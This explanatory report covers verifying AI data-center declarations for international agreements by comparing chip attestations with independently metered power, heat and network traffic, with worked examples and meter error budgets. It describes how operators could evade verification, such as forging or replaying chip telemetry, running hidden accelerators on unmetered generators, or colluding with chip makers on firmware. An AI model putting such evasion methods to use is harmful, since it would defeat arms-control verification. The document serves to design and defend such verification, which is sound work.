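# Checking AI chip attestations against the power, network traffic and heat of a data center

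## What the chips report and what outside instruments can measure

Companies train and run large AI models in data centers that hold thousands of specialized chips. Proposed AI agreements would limit what those chips may do, for instance by capping the size of a training run. A data center's operator would declare which chips it has and what work they ran in a given period. An outside verifier would then have to find out whether the declaration is true.

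Recent AI chips can provide some of the evidence by producing an attestation, a cryptographically signed report about their own identity, firmware or state. Working chips also draw electricity, exchange data with other chips and give off heat, so a verifier with its own meters can compare the operator's declaration with readings that never passed through the operator's machines.

### Accelerators, training and inference

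The chips are accelerators, processors that perform many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed for computer graphics and later adapted to the matrix multiplications that neural networks rely on. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites workload studies in which these multiplications make up over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. Nearly all the research on outside measurement uses NVIDIA data center GPUs, mainly the A100, H100 and H200.

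A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, which in a large model number in the billions. Training is the process of adjusting them. Inference is the use of the finished network, for example to answer a user's question. Training proceeds in steps, each with four phases:

1. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples $X$ through the network with its current weights $W$ and compute a loss $L$, a number for how far the outputs fall short of the desired ones.
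2. In the backward pass, they work back through the network to find the gradient, $g_i = \nabla_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i))$, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight.
3. In the exchange of gradients, chips that have worked on different examples combine their results over the network.
4. In the optimizer update, they change the weights by a rule $u$ that depends on the current gradient and possibly on earlier ones: $W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i)$.

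The two formulas come from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and are general enough to cover the common training algorithms. A large run repeats the cycle thousands or millions of times over weeks or months (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). The largest networks do not fit into one chip's memory, so engineers also divide the weights among many chips, which adds to the traffic between them.

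Inference needs only the forward pass, so a chip that serves users has no gradients to send. Shavit notes that inference needs far less bandwidth between chips than training does. Training also has a distinct power pattern, the iteration cadence, in which power rises while the chips compute and falls while they communicate, about once a second in large runs. At a finer scale, the optimizer update is also visible in the power signal. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) write in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that memory bandwidth probably limits the speed of this phase, so the chip's arithmetic units have less to do and the signal goes quieter.

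### What an attestation covers

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing features, describes how a GPU attests. Each GPU has a secret key fused into its hardware, with a certificate that leads back to NVIDIA. At start-up, the chip combines this key with hashes of its firmware (short fingerprints that change if the code changes) to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its reports. To check the GPU, a verifier first follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks NVIDIA's servers whether the company has revoked any of them. It then requests the report, which holds 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Finally, it compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware version, and any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the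 expected state.

The security literature calls these hashes "measurements", which is confusing in the present context, since nobody has measured anything physical.

The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists all the statements that NVIDIA's checking software can return, with 31 entries for each GPU. Most concern either certificates and signatures or the files that hold NVIDIA's reference values. Others give the hardware model, a unique identifier, and the driver and firmware versions, or show whether the hashes match, whether secure boot (which restricts the chip to approved firmware) is on, and whether debugging facilities are enabled. Another entry confirms that the report contains the random number sent with the request, so that an operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one. The list has no count of operations, hours of use or description of the programs that ran. NVIDIA's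 *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends attestation to network cards and switches, also to establish that a device is authentic and has the expected firmware.

In confidential computing, the attestation can extend from the GPU to the virtual machine that controls it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the result as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. Two GPUs could pass the same check, and then one could train a model for a month while the other answers chat messages. Monfared and colleagues write that attestation tools can verify where a workload came from and whether it is isolated from others, but do not reveal how the hardware is used.

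Even the narrower statements may be unreliable. Confidential computing is designed mainly to protect a customer's data from the owner of the machine. A verifier must also guard against the owner, but this owner may be a state with unlimited time alone with the chip. NVIDIA's design does not promise to resist advanced physical attacks, as Monfared and colleagues point out, and researchers have already broken some of its protections at low cost. Shavit anticipated such attacks in 2023 and proposed that inspectors examine a random sample of chips, because most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide.

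Attestation is still useful because a verifier has to know which chips are in the building before it can predict how much power they should draw. A signed list of hardware models and firmware versions is a better starting point than an unsigned one.

### Telemetry under the operator's control

Chips contain sensors whose readings give some indication of the work they are doing. NVIDIA's management library, NVML, reports power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and the percentage of time the chip is busy, updated tens of times a second. Collecting these readings, called telemetry, takes almost no computing power. They also reveal little that a company would want to keep secret. Rahman and Tajdari observe in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that a program can look for training in them without access to the model's weights, data or code.

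The operator can interfere with these numbers because they pass from a sensor inside the chip through firmware, a driver and monitoring software on a server that the operator administers. Gargiulo and Kulp write that the operator can report values that no sensor measured, or replay telemetry recorded during permitted work while something else runs. A better detection program would not solve either problem, since the data it receives may be accurate data about the wrong event. Monfared and colleagues write that even an H100 has no sealed log of its use, and that someone with administrator rights on the host server can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters.

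A signature on the telemetry would prove only which key signed the numbers, which could have been false before signing. For signed telemetry to be trustworthy, the whole path from sensor to signature would have to resist tampering, and the monitoring firmware would have to attest to its own integrity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) states that such read paths and firmware do not yet exist, though there are proposals for attested usage counters.

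An off-chip sensor avoids the problem because it is separate from the operator's hardware and software. It can be a meter on the power feed, a current probe around a cable, or an antenna, microphone or thermal camera beside the rack. The operator can still change the true current by changing what the chip does, but that requires altering the computation or the machine, which is much harder than altering a file.

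### Comparing the declaration with the readings

The verifier uses the declaration to predict what its instruments should read, then subtracts the prediction from the actual readings. The difference is called the discrepancy, and a large one needs an explanation. The cause could be hidden compute, meaning operations that ran on the monitored machines but were not declared. It could also be a poor prediction, an unusually hot week or a faulty meter.

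The prediction is hard because no instrument counts operations directly. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's utilization, the share of its theoretical peak that it achieves, can range from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work and on how well engineers have tuned it. They suggest three partly compatible ways around this problem.

The crudest is to count the hours for which chips were active and ask how many of those hours the declared work would need:

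$$\text{chip-hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{utilization}}$$

Suppose an operator with H100s declares a training run of $1.44 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and the meters show a million active chip-hours. An H100 can do roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second in a 16-bit number format, or $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ an hour. At 40% utilization, the declared run takes a million chip-hours, which accounts for all the metered time. But if the operator's engineers achieved 50%, the run took only 800,000 chip-hours, and 200,000 were free for other work. The verifier can guard against this by assuming 50%, but then an honest operator that achieved only 40% has 200,000 chip-hours it cannot explain. Baker and colleagues prefer assuming too high a utilization to assuming one that is too low, and suggest that the verifier help honest operators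 reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

The second method estimates the number of operations from the electricity the chips used. The energy total is useful because every operation uses some energy, but it is ambiguous because the amount per operation varies. A small number of energy-intensive operations can use as much energy as a large number of efficient ones. In the third method, the verifier compares the detailed pattern of power or traffic over time with the pattern expected from the declared work.

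These methods can help check how much computation ran or what kind it was. The amount matters for rules such as a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, the figure in a 2023 United States executive order that is no longer in force. Kimpson and colleagues address only the amount. An operator that declares a month of inference and trains a model instead might use about the same total energy, but the pattern of power use would differ. Gargiulo and Kulp look for that pattern at the cable of a single GPU, while *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for it in the power of a whole facility, because a realistic agreement will rarely give inspectors such close access to the chips.

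Neither answer is much use if the data center can draw unmetered electricity. Baker and colleagues therefore add inspections for hidden power cables and backup generators, and suggest checking the metered power against the cooling equipment and the heat that leaves the site.

### What each party controls

The research papers mostly use terms from computer security and call the operator the "prover". Kimpson and colleagues describe a prover that controls nearly everything inside the machines, including the programs, the values being multiplied, the number formats, the clock speeds and the idle states, all of which affect power use. The verifier controls the meter, but the meter gives only one total. The verifier therefore cannot separate the energy used by declared work, hidden work and overhead such as idle chips and fans.

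That analysis depends on two assumptions. The first is that the operator cannot forge the meter reading, which in practice depends on tamper-evident enclosures and regular inspection. The second is that the declared work really ran. An operator could declare extra work that never ran and use the electricity for something else, and the metered total would still match. The verifier therefore has to establish separately that the work ran, for example by re-execution, which means running samples of the declared work again on the verifier's own hardware.

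The operator's motives narrow the problem somewhat. Shavit describes a "covert adversary", a party that will break the rules only if it can go on looking compliant. Openly refusing to let inspectors in would count against it. The adversary may still be very capable, because the agreements are largely between states, and a state can sacrifice a large part of its computing power to conceal violations.

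Attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip maker, which holds the root certificate, signs the firmware and publishes the reference values. Shavit raises the possibility that a chip maker and an operator collude on firmware with a hidden way to switch off logging. In an agreement between the United States and China, one side would always be relying on the other side's suppliers or on its own.

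The instruments also pose a risk to operators. Researchers have recovered the architecture of a neural network from a GPU's magnetic emissions, so a sensitive probe might capture trade secrets along with the evidence of compliance. To limit this risk, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the same simple, openly published sensor designs, and that inspectors read the logs on site under the operator's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do.

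### Where the proposal came from

In Shavit's 2023 scheme, a chip's firmware would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments, and the operator would keep a transcript of each training run, detailed enough to show how those weights came about. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the transcripts. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculated that inspecting 771 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about $10^{25}$ operations within a month of its end. The scheme had no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing exempt work such as climate modeling, a gap that outside sensors might help to fill.

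Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered classifying a chip's work from outside by measuring its power draw and the data flowing in and out. They doubted this would work against a determined state, which could accept 20% slower training if that made it look like inference. As a remedy, they proposed giving an inspector temporary access to the code. The inspector would record the chip's power draw while reviewing the program it was running, and afterwards would check only that the power draw stayed close to the recording.

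Baker and colleagues went further in July 2025 and made off-chip analog sensors one of six largely independent layers of verification. Security features inside the chips are another layer, and network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between machines, are a third. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Separate instruments are useful partly because they could save money. When the same chip does the work and reports on it, a security flaw may be impossible to fix after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Off-chip sensors can be added to existing hardware. They are best suited to detecting large violations, since Baker and colleagues expect small-scale use to be lost within the margins of error.

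The method is still at the research stage, and the experiments on it that appeared in 2026 are small. Kimpson and colleagues measured A100s, while Gargiulo and Kulp recorded a single H200 in a facility built for such research. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is also based on recordings from an H200. Baker and colleagues write that the method still needs suitable sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, and models that predict how much power a given workload will draw on a given cluster. They also call for pilot programs and for teams that try to cheat the system before anyone relies on it.

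## Turning a declaration into expected power, heat and traffic

The verifier needs two lists from the declaration to predict the meter readings. It uses the list of chips to calculate the most power the site could draw, and the list of jobs to calculate how much it should have drawn.

### The example facility

Suppose a data center has 10,000 accelerators, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second. At full load, each draws 1 kW, including its share of the server's ordinary processors, memory and fans, so together they draw 10 MW. Cooling and conversion losses add 20%, so the meter where electricity enters the site would read 12 MW.

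The operator declares that for 30 days the facility did nothing but inference, with an average computing load of 6 MW, or 7.2 MW at the site meter. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so at full capacity the accelerators could have done

$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 2.6 \times 10^6 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations.}$$

### Checking the number of chips

Scher and Thiergart describe a simple check called power accounting. The verifier uses the type and number of declared chips to calculate how much power the data center should draw, then compares this with the actual draw. If the two match, the building is less likely to contain undeclared chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also lists power monitoring, alongside physical inspections and supply-chain tracking.

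The expected power depends heavily on how many watts the verifier assigns to each chip. An H100 alone draws up to 700 W. A server with eight of them has a rated maximum of 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) multiplies the power of every type of chip by 2.03 to allow for other hardware, which would give 1.42 kW for an H100. Its estimates correlate at 0.97 with the figures that owners report. However, large and small supercomputers differ so much in power that the correlation could be high even if the estimate for a single site were badly wrong. The estimates are also for theoretical peak power, and average consumption is usually a fraction of that.

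Measured power draw is lower than the rated maximum. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that an eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory drew 7.92 kW while training a language model, or 0.99 kW per chip, and never more than 8.48 kW, even in a stress test. The example facility would have 1,250 such servers. A verifier that relied on the rated maximum would accept a computing load of up to 12.75 MW, but the servers would draw only 9.9 MW if they all ran that training job. The difference could power almost 2,900 undeclared accelerators doing the same work.

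Even with the right wattage, the check works best when the declared chips are busy. If the computing load in the example were 9 MW instead of 6 MW, the extra 3 MW could have gone to undeclared work on declared chips or to undeclared chips. Only a load above 10 MW would prove that the building holds more equipment than the operator listed.

Scher and Thiergart add that power accounting is difficult when a data center mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other chips. They cite an estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so the efficiency of chips two years apart would differ by a factor of about 2.5. An attested list of chip models helps the verifier account for the mix of generations, but the verifier still needs an inventory of the other equipment.

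### Counting the declared operations

For each job, the verifier needs the number of parameters in the model, $N$ (essentially its weights), and the number of tokens it processed, $D$. Tokens are the pieces of words that language models read and write. Two rules of thumb then give the number of operations:

$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6ND, \qquad C_{\text{inference}} \approx 2ND.$$

These formulas apply to dense models, which use every weight for every token. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the factor of 2. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the factor for training is 6. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Many newer models use only some of their weights for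 each token, and for these $N$ should include only the weights in use.

Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, use a more detailed formula for one training step of a language model:

$$C_{\text{step}} = 96\,B\,S\,L\,H^2\left(1 + \frac{S}{6H} + \frac{V}{16LH}\right)$$

Here $B$ is the number of text sequences in the step, $S$ the tokens per sequence, $L$ the number of layers, $H$ the width of each layer and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The second term in the brackets covers comparing tokens, which grows with text length, and the third covers finally choosing among words.

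Newkirk and colleagues describe the coefficient of 96 as six operations per parameter. But a standard model of this kind has about $12LH^2$ parameters, so 96 works out to eight operations per parameter per token. The two extra operations match a second forward pass. Chips often repeat forward calculations during training because storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory.

This repetition matters because a power meter responds to every operation the chip executes, including repeated ones. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of $10^{25}$ operations when the chips did $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. The operator therefore has to declare how much the chips recomputed. Inference is simpler because, as Baker and colleagues note, it involves no such repetition by default. For either kind of job, they suggest the verifier could check the count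 by running operation-counting software during re-execution.

### From operations to the meter

Kimpson and colleagues write the power of a machine at time $t$ as

$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t),$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy per operation and $P_0$ is the overhead power. The energy per operation is only a few trillionths of a joule (picojoules, pJ). On an A100 multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers, they measured 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, including the chip's idle power. Across all the number formats they tested, the range was 0.786 to 19.5 pJ, so the declaration also has to state the format.

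For the example facility, suppose that the declared inference used a dense model with 70 billion parameters and processed 37 trillion tokens. Suppose also that an idle accelerator draws 0.2 kW with its share of the server, and that a busy one reaches 40% of its peak speed. Going from idle to busy then takes an extra 800 W and yields $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, which is 2 pJ per operation. The prediction for the 30 days is as follows:

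| Item | Calculation | Energy | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared operations | 2 × 70 billion × 37 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁴, at 2 pJ each | 2,880 MWh | 4 MW |
| Idle power of the servers | 10,000 × 0.2 kW | 1,440 MWh | 2 MW |
| Computing load | Sum of the two rows above | 4,320 MWh | 6 MW |
| Site meter | Computing load × 1.2 | 5,184 MWh | 7.2 MW |

The computing load is the same as if half the accelerators were busy all month and the other half were idle. The declared work uses only a fifth of the operations the facility could perform, but it draws 60% of the facility's maximum power.

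The last multiplier is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity use of the whole site divided by that of the computing equipment. Fans inside the servers count as computing equipment because a server's meter cannot separate their power use from that of the chips. PUE also multiplies errors, so at a PUE of 1.2, an error of 100 kW in the verifier's prediction of the computing load becomes an error of 120 kW in the prediction for the site meter.

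The same figures also give rough estimates of heat and network traffic. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so about 7.2 MW of heat should leave the site. Traffic between servers should be light, since the chips have no gradients to exchange.

### How much power real servers draw

This calculation assumed round numbers, but measurements on H100 servers show roughly how much real values can vary. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports power measurements taken every tenth of a second during training and inference on four-H100 servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. The table combines some of these results with those from eight-GPU servers.

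| Work | Server power | Per accelerator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, 4 GPUs | 0.42 kW | 0.11 kW | Vercellino and colleagues |
| Idle, 8 GPUs | 1.86 kW | 0.23 kW | Latif and colleagues |
| Training an image classifier, small batches | 4.68 kW | 0.59 kW | Latif and colleagues |
| Training an image classifier, large batches | 6.26 kW | 0.78 kW | Latif and colleagues |
| Training a 13-billion-parameter language model | 7.92 kW | 0.99 kW | Latif and colleagues |
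| Training GPT-3 on 64 servers | 7.67 kW | 0.96 kW | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Inference with a 70-billion-parameter model, many requests | 2.9 kW | 0.73 kW | Vercellino and colleagues |

The table's training and inference figures cover different parts of the server, so they don't show that inference takes a quarter less power than training. Vercellino and colleagues added up the readings of sensors in the GPUs and ordinary processors, which leaves out fans and other parts. Latif and colleagues metered the whole server at the rack's power supply. This difference probably also explains part of the gap between the two idle figures. In the example, replacing one idle figure with the other would change the predicted computing load by more than 600 kW.

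Batch size, the number of examples a chip processes together, has an even larger effect on energy. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, with the same number of passes through the same data, so the number of operations was nearly the same. With 512 images per batch, training took over 26 hours and used 123 kWh, and the GPUs were busy an average of 36% of the time. With 4,096 images, it took about 5 hours and used 30 kWh. A verifier that knew the exact number of operations but not the batch size could be wrong about the energy by a factor of four. An operator with thousands of expensive chips has good reason to avoid such waste, and Newkirk and colleagues left the small-batch run out of their final model because they considered it atypical.

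Inference has a similar problem because servers can answer many requests together. In tests by Vercellino and colleagues, server power leveled off at about 2.9 kW before the rate reached 100 requests a second, but the number of tokens produced per second kept rising until the rate approached 1,000. Between those rates, power alone is a poor guide to how many requests a server handled.

Power draw also depends on the type of model. Newkirk and colleagues found that image classifiers draw steady power during training, while language models alternate between high and low power. Vercellino and colleagues saw even larger swings when they trained an image generator on 16 servers. Total power moved between about 12 and 48 kW because the program regularly paused training to generate test images. A prediction based only on the training steps would miss these pauses.

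Newkirk and colleagues predicted average server power from the number of operations per training step, using a fitted curve that starts at idle power and flattens as the number of operations grows. The mean error was 11.4%, compared with 27–37% for predictions from the rated maximum. For the example's computing load, an 11.4% error is still about 680 kW.

Two runs in the data trained the same 70-billion-parameter model with the same number of operations per server in each step, so the operation count would not distinguish them. Yet the servers averaged 7.73 kW each in a group of 8 and 5.91 kW each in a group of 64. The larger group finished in about two minutes, so start-up time may explain much of the difference.

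Differences between jobs partly average out across a facility, but the total load still depends on how many servers are in use and when. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at two sites using their measured profiles. With every server occupied, a site that ran training jobs reached 73% of its rated power, and an inference site reached 80%. Demand at the inference site rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m. A verifier should therefore predict the load hour by hour, because a monthly average could hide undeclared work at night if the declared work used less energy than expected during the day.

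### Interpreting an excess or a shortfall

Suppose the computing load in the example averages 6.3 MW instead of the predicted 6 MW. The extra 300 kW (360 kW at the site meter) could have powered undeclared work on accelerators that the declaration treats as idle. It could also have powered undeclared accelerators, which inspectors might find by counting chips. Innocent explanations include smaller batches or higher idle server power than the verifier assumed, and errors in the meter.

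If the load averages 5.7 MW, below the expected level, some of the declared work may not have run, or some of the supply may bypass the meter. The shortfall could also mean that the operator's engineers had made the service more efficient. Kimpson and colleagues, who assume that the declared work ran, treat only high readings as suspicious, since hidden work can only add to the electricity use.

The simplest way to judge the size of the 300 kW excess is to ask how many accelerators it could run. At 1 kW each, the answer is 300. Working at 40% utilization for the whole 30 days, they would do

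$$300 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 2.6 \times 10^6 \approx 3 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations.}$$

That is about 1% of the facility's capacity and roughly enough to train GPT-3. At that rate, the operator would need about 27 years to reach $10^{26}$ operations. But the operator could hide more than this, because the calculation assumes that hidden operations use as much energy as ordinary ones.

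## Placing the meters and adding up the errors

The 300 kW excess in the example is evidence of hidden compute only if it is larger than the likely errors in the readings and the prediction. Those errors depend partly on where the verifier puts its meters.

### Four places for a meter

A verifier can meter the grid connection, the feed to each computer hall, the racks, or the supply cables of individual chips. Baker and colleagues write that a few standard electricity meters might cover a whole data center. Precise readings for single chips might require a new server design, with a device called an interposer between each chip and its power supply. Readings taken close to the chips tend to have smaller errors, because they include less power used by other equipment, which the verifier must estimate and subtract. But *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026)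 notes that external meters do not scale easily to large clusters.

The table compares the four places. It lists the number of instruments as a rough guide to cost, assuming each rack in the example holds four servers of eight chips.

| Metering point | What the reading covers | What it misses | Instruments in the example | What to seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | All the power the site buys, including cooling | Generators, stored energy, other feeds | One or two | A meter cabinet |
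| Hall feed | Servers, network equipment, anything else on the circuit | Undeclared machines elsewhere on the site | A handful | Switchboards |
| Rack | The servers in one rack | Cables that enter the rack by another route | Over 300 | Every rack |
| Chip supply cable | One accelerator | The rest of the server and any chip without a meter | 10,000 | Every server enclosure |

Many racks already have power distribution units that measure what they deliver. Staff at EPFL, a Swiss university, used such units in 2024 to measure Kuma, a cluster of H100s. In 2025 they measured it again with separate meters on the rails that feed the racks. Both times, 80 servers ran the same benchmark. Average power was 274.4 kW at the rack units and 291.9 kW at the rails, a difference of 6%.

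Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green 500*, give three reasons for the gap. The rails also fed cooling fans and the network of a neighboring group of servers, the two kinds of meter added up energy differently, and the rack readings were noisy. The cluster also ran the benchmark 3% faster after repairs and a software update. In the example facility, 6% of the computing load would be about 360 kW, more than the whole excess. A verifier therefore needs to know exactly what each circuit powers.

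Kuma's rack units also sent their readings over the network to a database that the cluster's own staff ran. A verifier could not trust such readings, so it would have to install its own rack meters and protect them with the tamper-evident packaging and cameras that Baker and colleagues suggest.

For the example facility, the hall feed is probably the best place for the main check because it leaves out most of the cooling and needs only a few instruments. The verifier should still meter the grid connection, because the difference between the two readings should match the declared cooling and conversion losses. If the operator hid a room with 300 kW of accelerators elsewhere on the site, the hall meters would miss it, but the ratio of site power to declared computing load would rise from 1.20 to 1.25.

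### Power that bypasses the meter

The energy used on a site comes from up to four sources:

$$E_{\text{used}} = E_{\text{grid}} + E_{\text{generators}} + E_{\text{other feeds}} + E_{\text{storage}}$$

The last term is the energy that batteries release minus the energy they take in. A verifier with a single meter at the grid connection knows only the first term.

Batteries mainly move consumption from one time to another. Suppose the example site has a 10 MWh battery that is full at the start of the month and empty at the end. Averaged over the month's 720 hours, it supplies only 14 kW, which hardly affects the monthly total. But it could run the whole computing load for more than an hour, so a verifier that compares power hour by hour must also meter the battery.

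Generators are a bigger problem, because one that supplies 1 MW could run 1,000 undeclared accelerators all month without adding anything to the grid reading. A diesel generator would burn roughly 180,000 liters in that time, and inspectors could look for evidence of that in delivery records and tank levels. A gas generator on a pipeline needs no deliveries, so the verifier would have to meter its output or its gas supply.

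Placing the hall meters after the last point where another source can join the circuit lets them record power from the grid, the generators and the batteries. Batteries close to the servers are normal equipment. At Kuma, two of the three phases on each rail came through an uninterruptible power supply, a battery system that keeps the servers running through short outages.

Meters in that position still miss any cable that enters the hall by another route. Inspectors therefore have to compare the site's wiring diagram with the cables in the building, including those under floors and inside racks. They also need to record the size of every generator and battery, and seal the switches that connect them. Some of this is routine in electricity billing. British rules for circuits of up to 10 MVA, in Elexon's *Code of Practice 3*, cover wiring diagrams and seals as well as accuracy. (An MVA, or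 megavolt-ampere, is close to a megawatt for most data centers.)

The inspectors would have to come back, since an operator could add a cable after the first visit. A more accurate meter would not replace these visits, because the readings can match the declaration perfectly while hidden accelerators run on an unmetered supply.

### The accuracy of billing meters

Meters that are accurate enough for billing are called revenue-grade. Most of the world uses the standard IEC 62053-22 (IEC's *Electricity metering equipment*, 2020), which defines accuracy classes 0.1S, 0.2S and 0.5S. The number in each class name is the largest permitted error in percent. Chauvin Arnoux Energy's *What is the accuracy of my measuring equipment?*, a guide from a meter manufacturer, explains that this limit holds only for stated currents and environmental conditions.

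The American counterpart was ANSI C12.20. The 1997 version, *American National Standard for Electricity Meters* (ANSI, 1997), allowed a class 0.2 meter to be off by 0.2% over most of its range and 0.4% at the lightest test load. It had separate allowances for other conditions, such as 0.3–0.5% for a poor power factor (when current and voltage are out of step). The 2015 edition also had a 0.1 class, according to *ANSI C12.20-2015* (Kelechava, 2017). The standard has since become part of a broader code, *American National Standard for Electric Meters* (ANSI, 2022).

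The current into a large building is too strong to pass through a meter directly, so transformers first scale down the current and voltage. Each transformer adds error. Elia, Belgium's grid operator, limits the error of the meter and both types of transformer in its *General technical requirements for private measurement* (2023). For loads of 10 MVA or more, it requires a class 0.2S meter, a class 0.2S current transformer and a class 0.2 voltage transformer. The example site can draw 12 MW, so it would fall into this group.

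If all three parts were off by their full 0.2% in the same direction, the total error would be 0.6%, or 43 kW at the site's average of 7.2 MW. If the errors were independent, the usual estimate would be the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.35%, or 25 kW. A meter error of 50 kW is therefore a cautious assumption for the example.

Error limits for complete metering systems are similar. The UK government's *Private Network Agreement Annex 7* (2017) allows an overall error of 0.5% on circuits above 100 MVA when the current is at least 10% of its rated value. Below 5% of rated current, the limit rises to 1.5%, so a metering system much too large for its load is less accurate.

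These standards do not cover everything a verifier needs. The IEC standard applies only to type tests, in which a laboratory examines samples of a design, so the verifier still has to test the meters it installs. Elia requires a precision check every five years and reserves the right to audit a meter on site at any time. The IEC standard also excludes tampering, partly because published methods for detecting fraud would help people commit it. A verifier would have to write its own requirements on tampering.

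### The sensors inside the chips

The operator controls the chips' built-in power sensors, so a verifier should not use them as its meter. The sensors' accuracy still matters because researchers use them to measure how much energy a workload needs, and any bias in the readings carries over into the predictions based on them. Kimpson and colleagues, for example, took their figures for energy per operation from an A100's own energy counter.

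In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and connected those they had at hand to an external meter. NVIDIA's documentation gave the accuracy of the GPUs' own power readings as ±5 W. The actual error grew with the load and was mostly within ±5%, which is ±35 W on a 700 W chip. It also differed between cards of the same model, probably because the small resistors that measure the current are not identical. But on any one card, the readings rose almost linearly with the true power, so comparisons between two jobs on the same chip are reliable.

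The 5% figure is approximate, partly because the external meter's current reading had a tolerance of ±0.5 A, which is 4% of the 12.5 A that Yang and colleagues describe as a normal load. In later work, Vercellino and colleagues cite the figure to support their own measurements, and Kimpson and colleagues use it as a working tolerance, although they note that NVIDIA documented it for much older chips.

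The sensors on the A100, and on the H100 in its instantaneous mode, also measure power for only 25 milliseconds out of every 100. When Yang and colleagues ran a load that switched on and off every 100 milliseconds on an A100, the standard deviation of the energy error reached 30%. Adding short delays between repetitions shifted the load relative to the sensor's timing and brought this below 5%. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that, even with newer software, NVIDIA GPUs still provide new values only about ten times a second.

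In the example, the declared operations account for 4 MW. If the verifier had calibrated its figure of 2 pJ per operation on one chip whose sensor was off by 5%, the prediction would be off by 200 kW. Calibrating on many chips would help if their sensors' errors were independent. Yang and colleagues write that the errors could average out over large numbers of GPUs, but this is not guaranteed.

### Errors that do not average out

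If each meter reading has an independent random error of size $s$, the average of $n$ readings has an error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. Elia requires a new value every four seconds, which is too slow to show the rhythm of training iterations but gives 648,000 readings in 30 days. Even if each reading of the 6 MW load were randomly off by 60 kW, the monthly average would be off by less than 0.1 kW. Kimpson and colleagues leave such noise out of their analysis for this reason, but add that it must have a mean of zero and statistical properties that don't change over time.

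Bias stays the same however long the verifier waits. A meter that reads 0.5% too high overstates the 6 MW load by 30 kW every day. Most prediction errors are also biases. If the servers' idle power is 20 W per chip higher than the verifier assumed, the prediction is too low by 200 kW all month.

A verifier could easily misjudge idle power by that much. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 62.9 and 96.2 W on idle A100 hardware, depending on what the chip had just been doing. The highest reading came right after a heavy job, and the power fell to 76.5 W over the next few readings. The average across a whole hall would not stay at the top of that range, but the verifier does not know where in the range it lies.

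Nominally identical servers can also behave differently. Richart and colleagues ran a benchmark 40 times on each of Kuma's servers, with and without pauses for cooling. Healthy servers kept the same speed, but several others slowed down after two or three runs without a pause. Defective thermal pads had left their GPUs too hot, and most of the affected servers recovered after the vendor replaced the pads. The effects of such faults partly cancel out across thousands of machines if the faults are scattered at random, but not if a whole delivery has the same defect.

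Settings and weather matter too. Capping the power of Kuma's GPUs cut the energy used for the same benchmark by about 20%, so the declaration has to include any such cap. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that one of its large training runs varied in speed by 1–2% with the time of day.

Cooling causes the largest error at the grid connection. If the verifier assumes a PUE of 1.20 and the true value is 1.25, the site meter will read 300 kW more than predicted, even if there is no hidden compute. The true value can change with the seasons. Kuma's waste heat goes to the campus heating system through heat pumps in winter, while water from Lake Geneva cools the cluster in summer. Richart and colleagues use a single estimate of 1.3 for the data center's PUE, which is enough for a yearly carbon footprint but not for this check. A heat meter on the cooling system could serve as a cross-check,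 but it would have its own errors.

### The smallest excess a verifier can rely on

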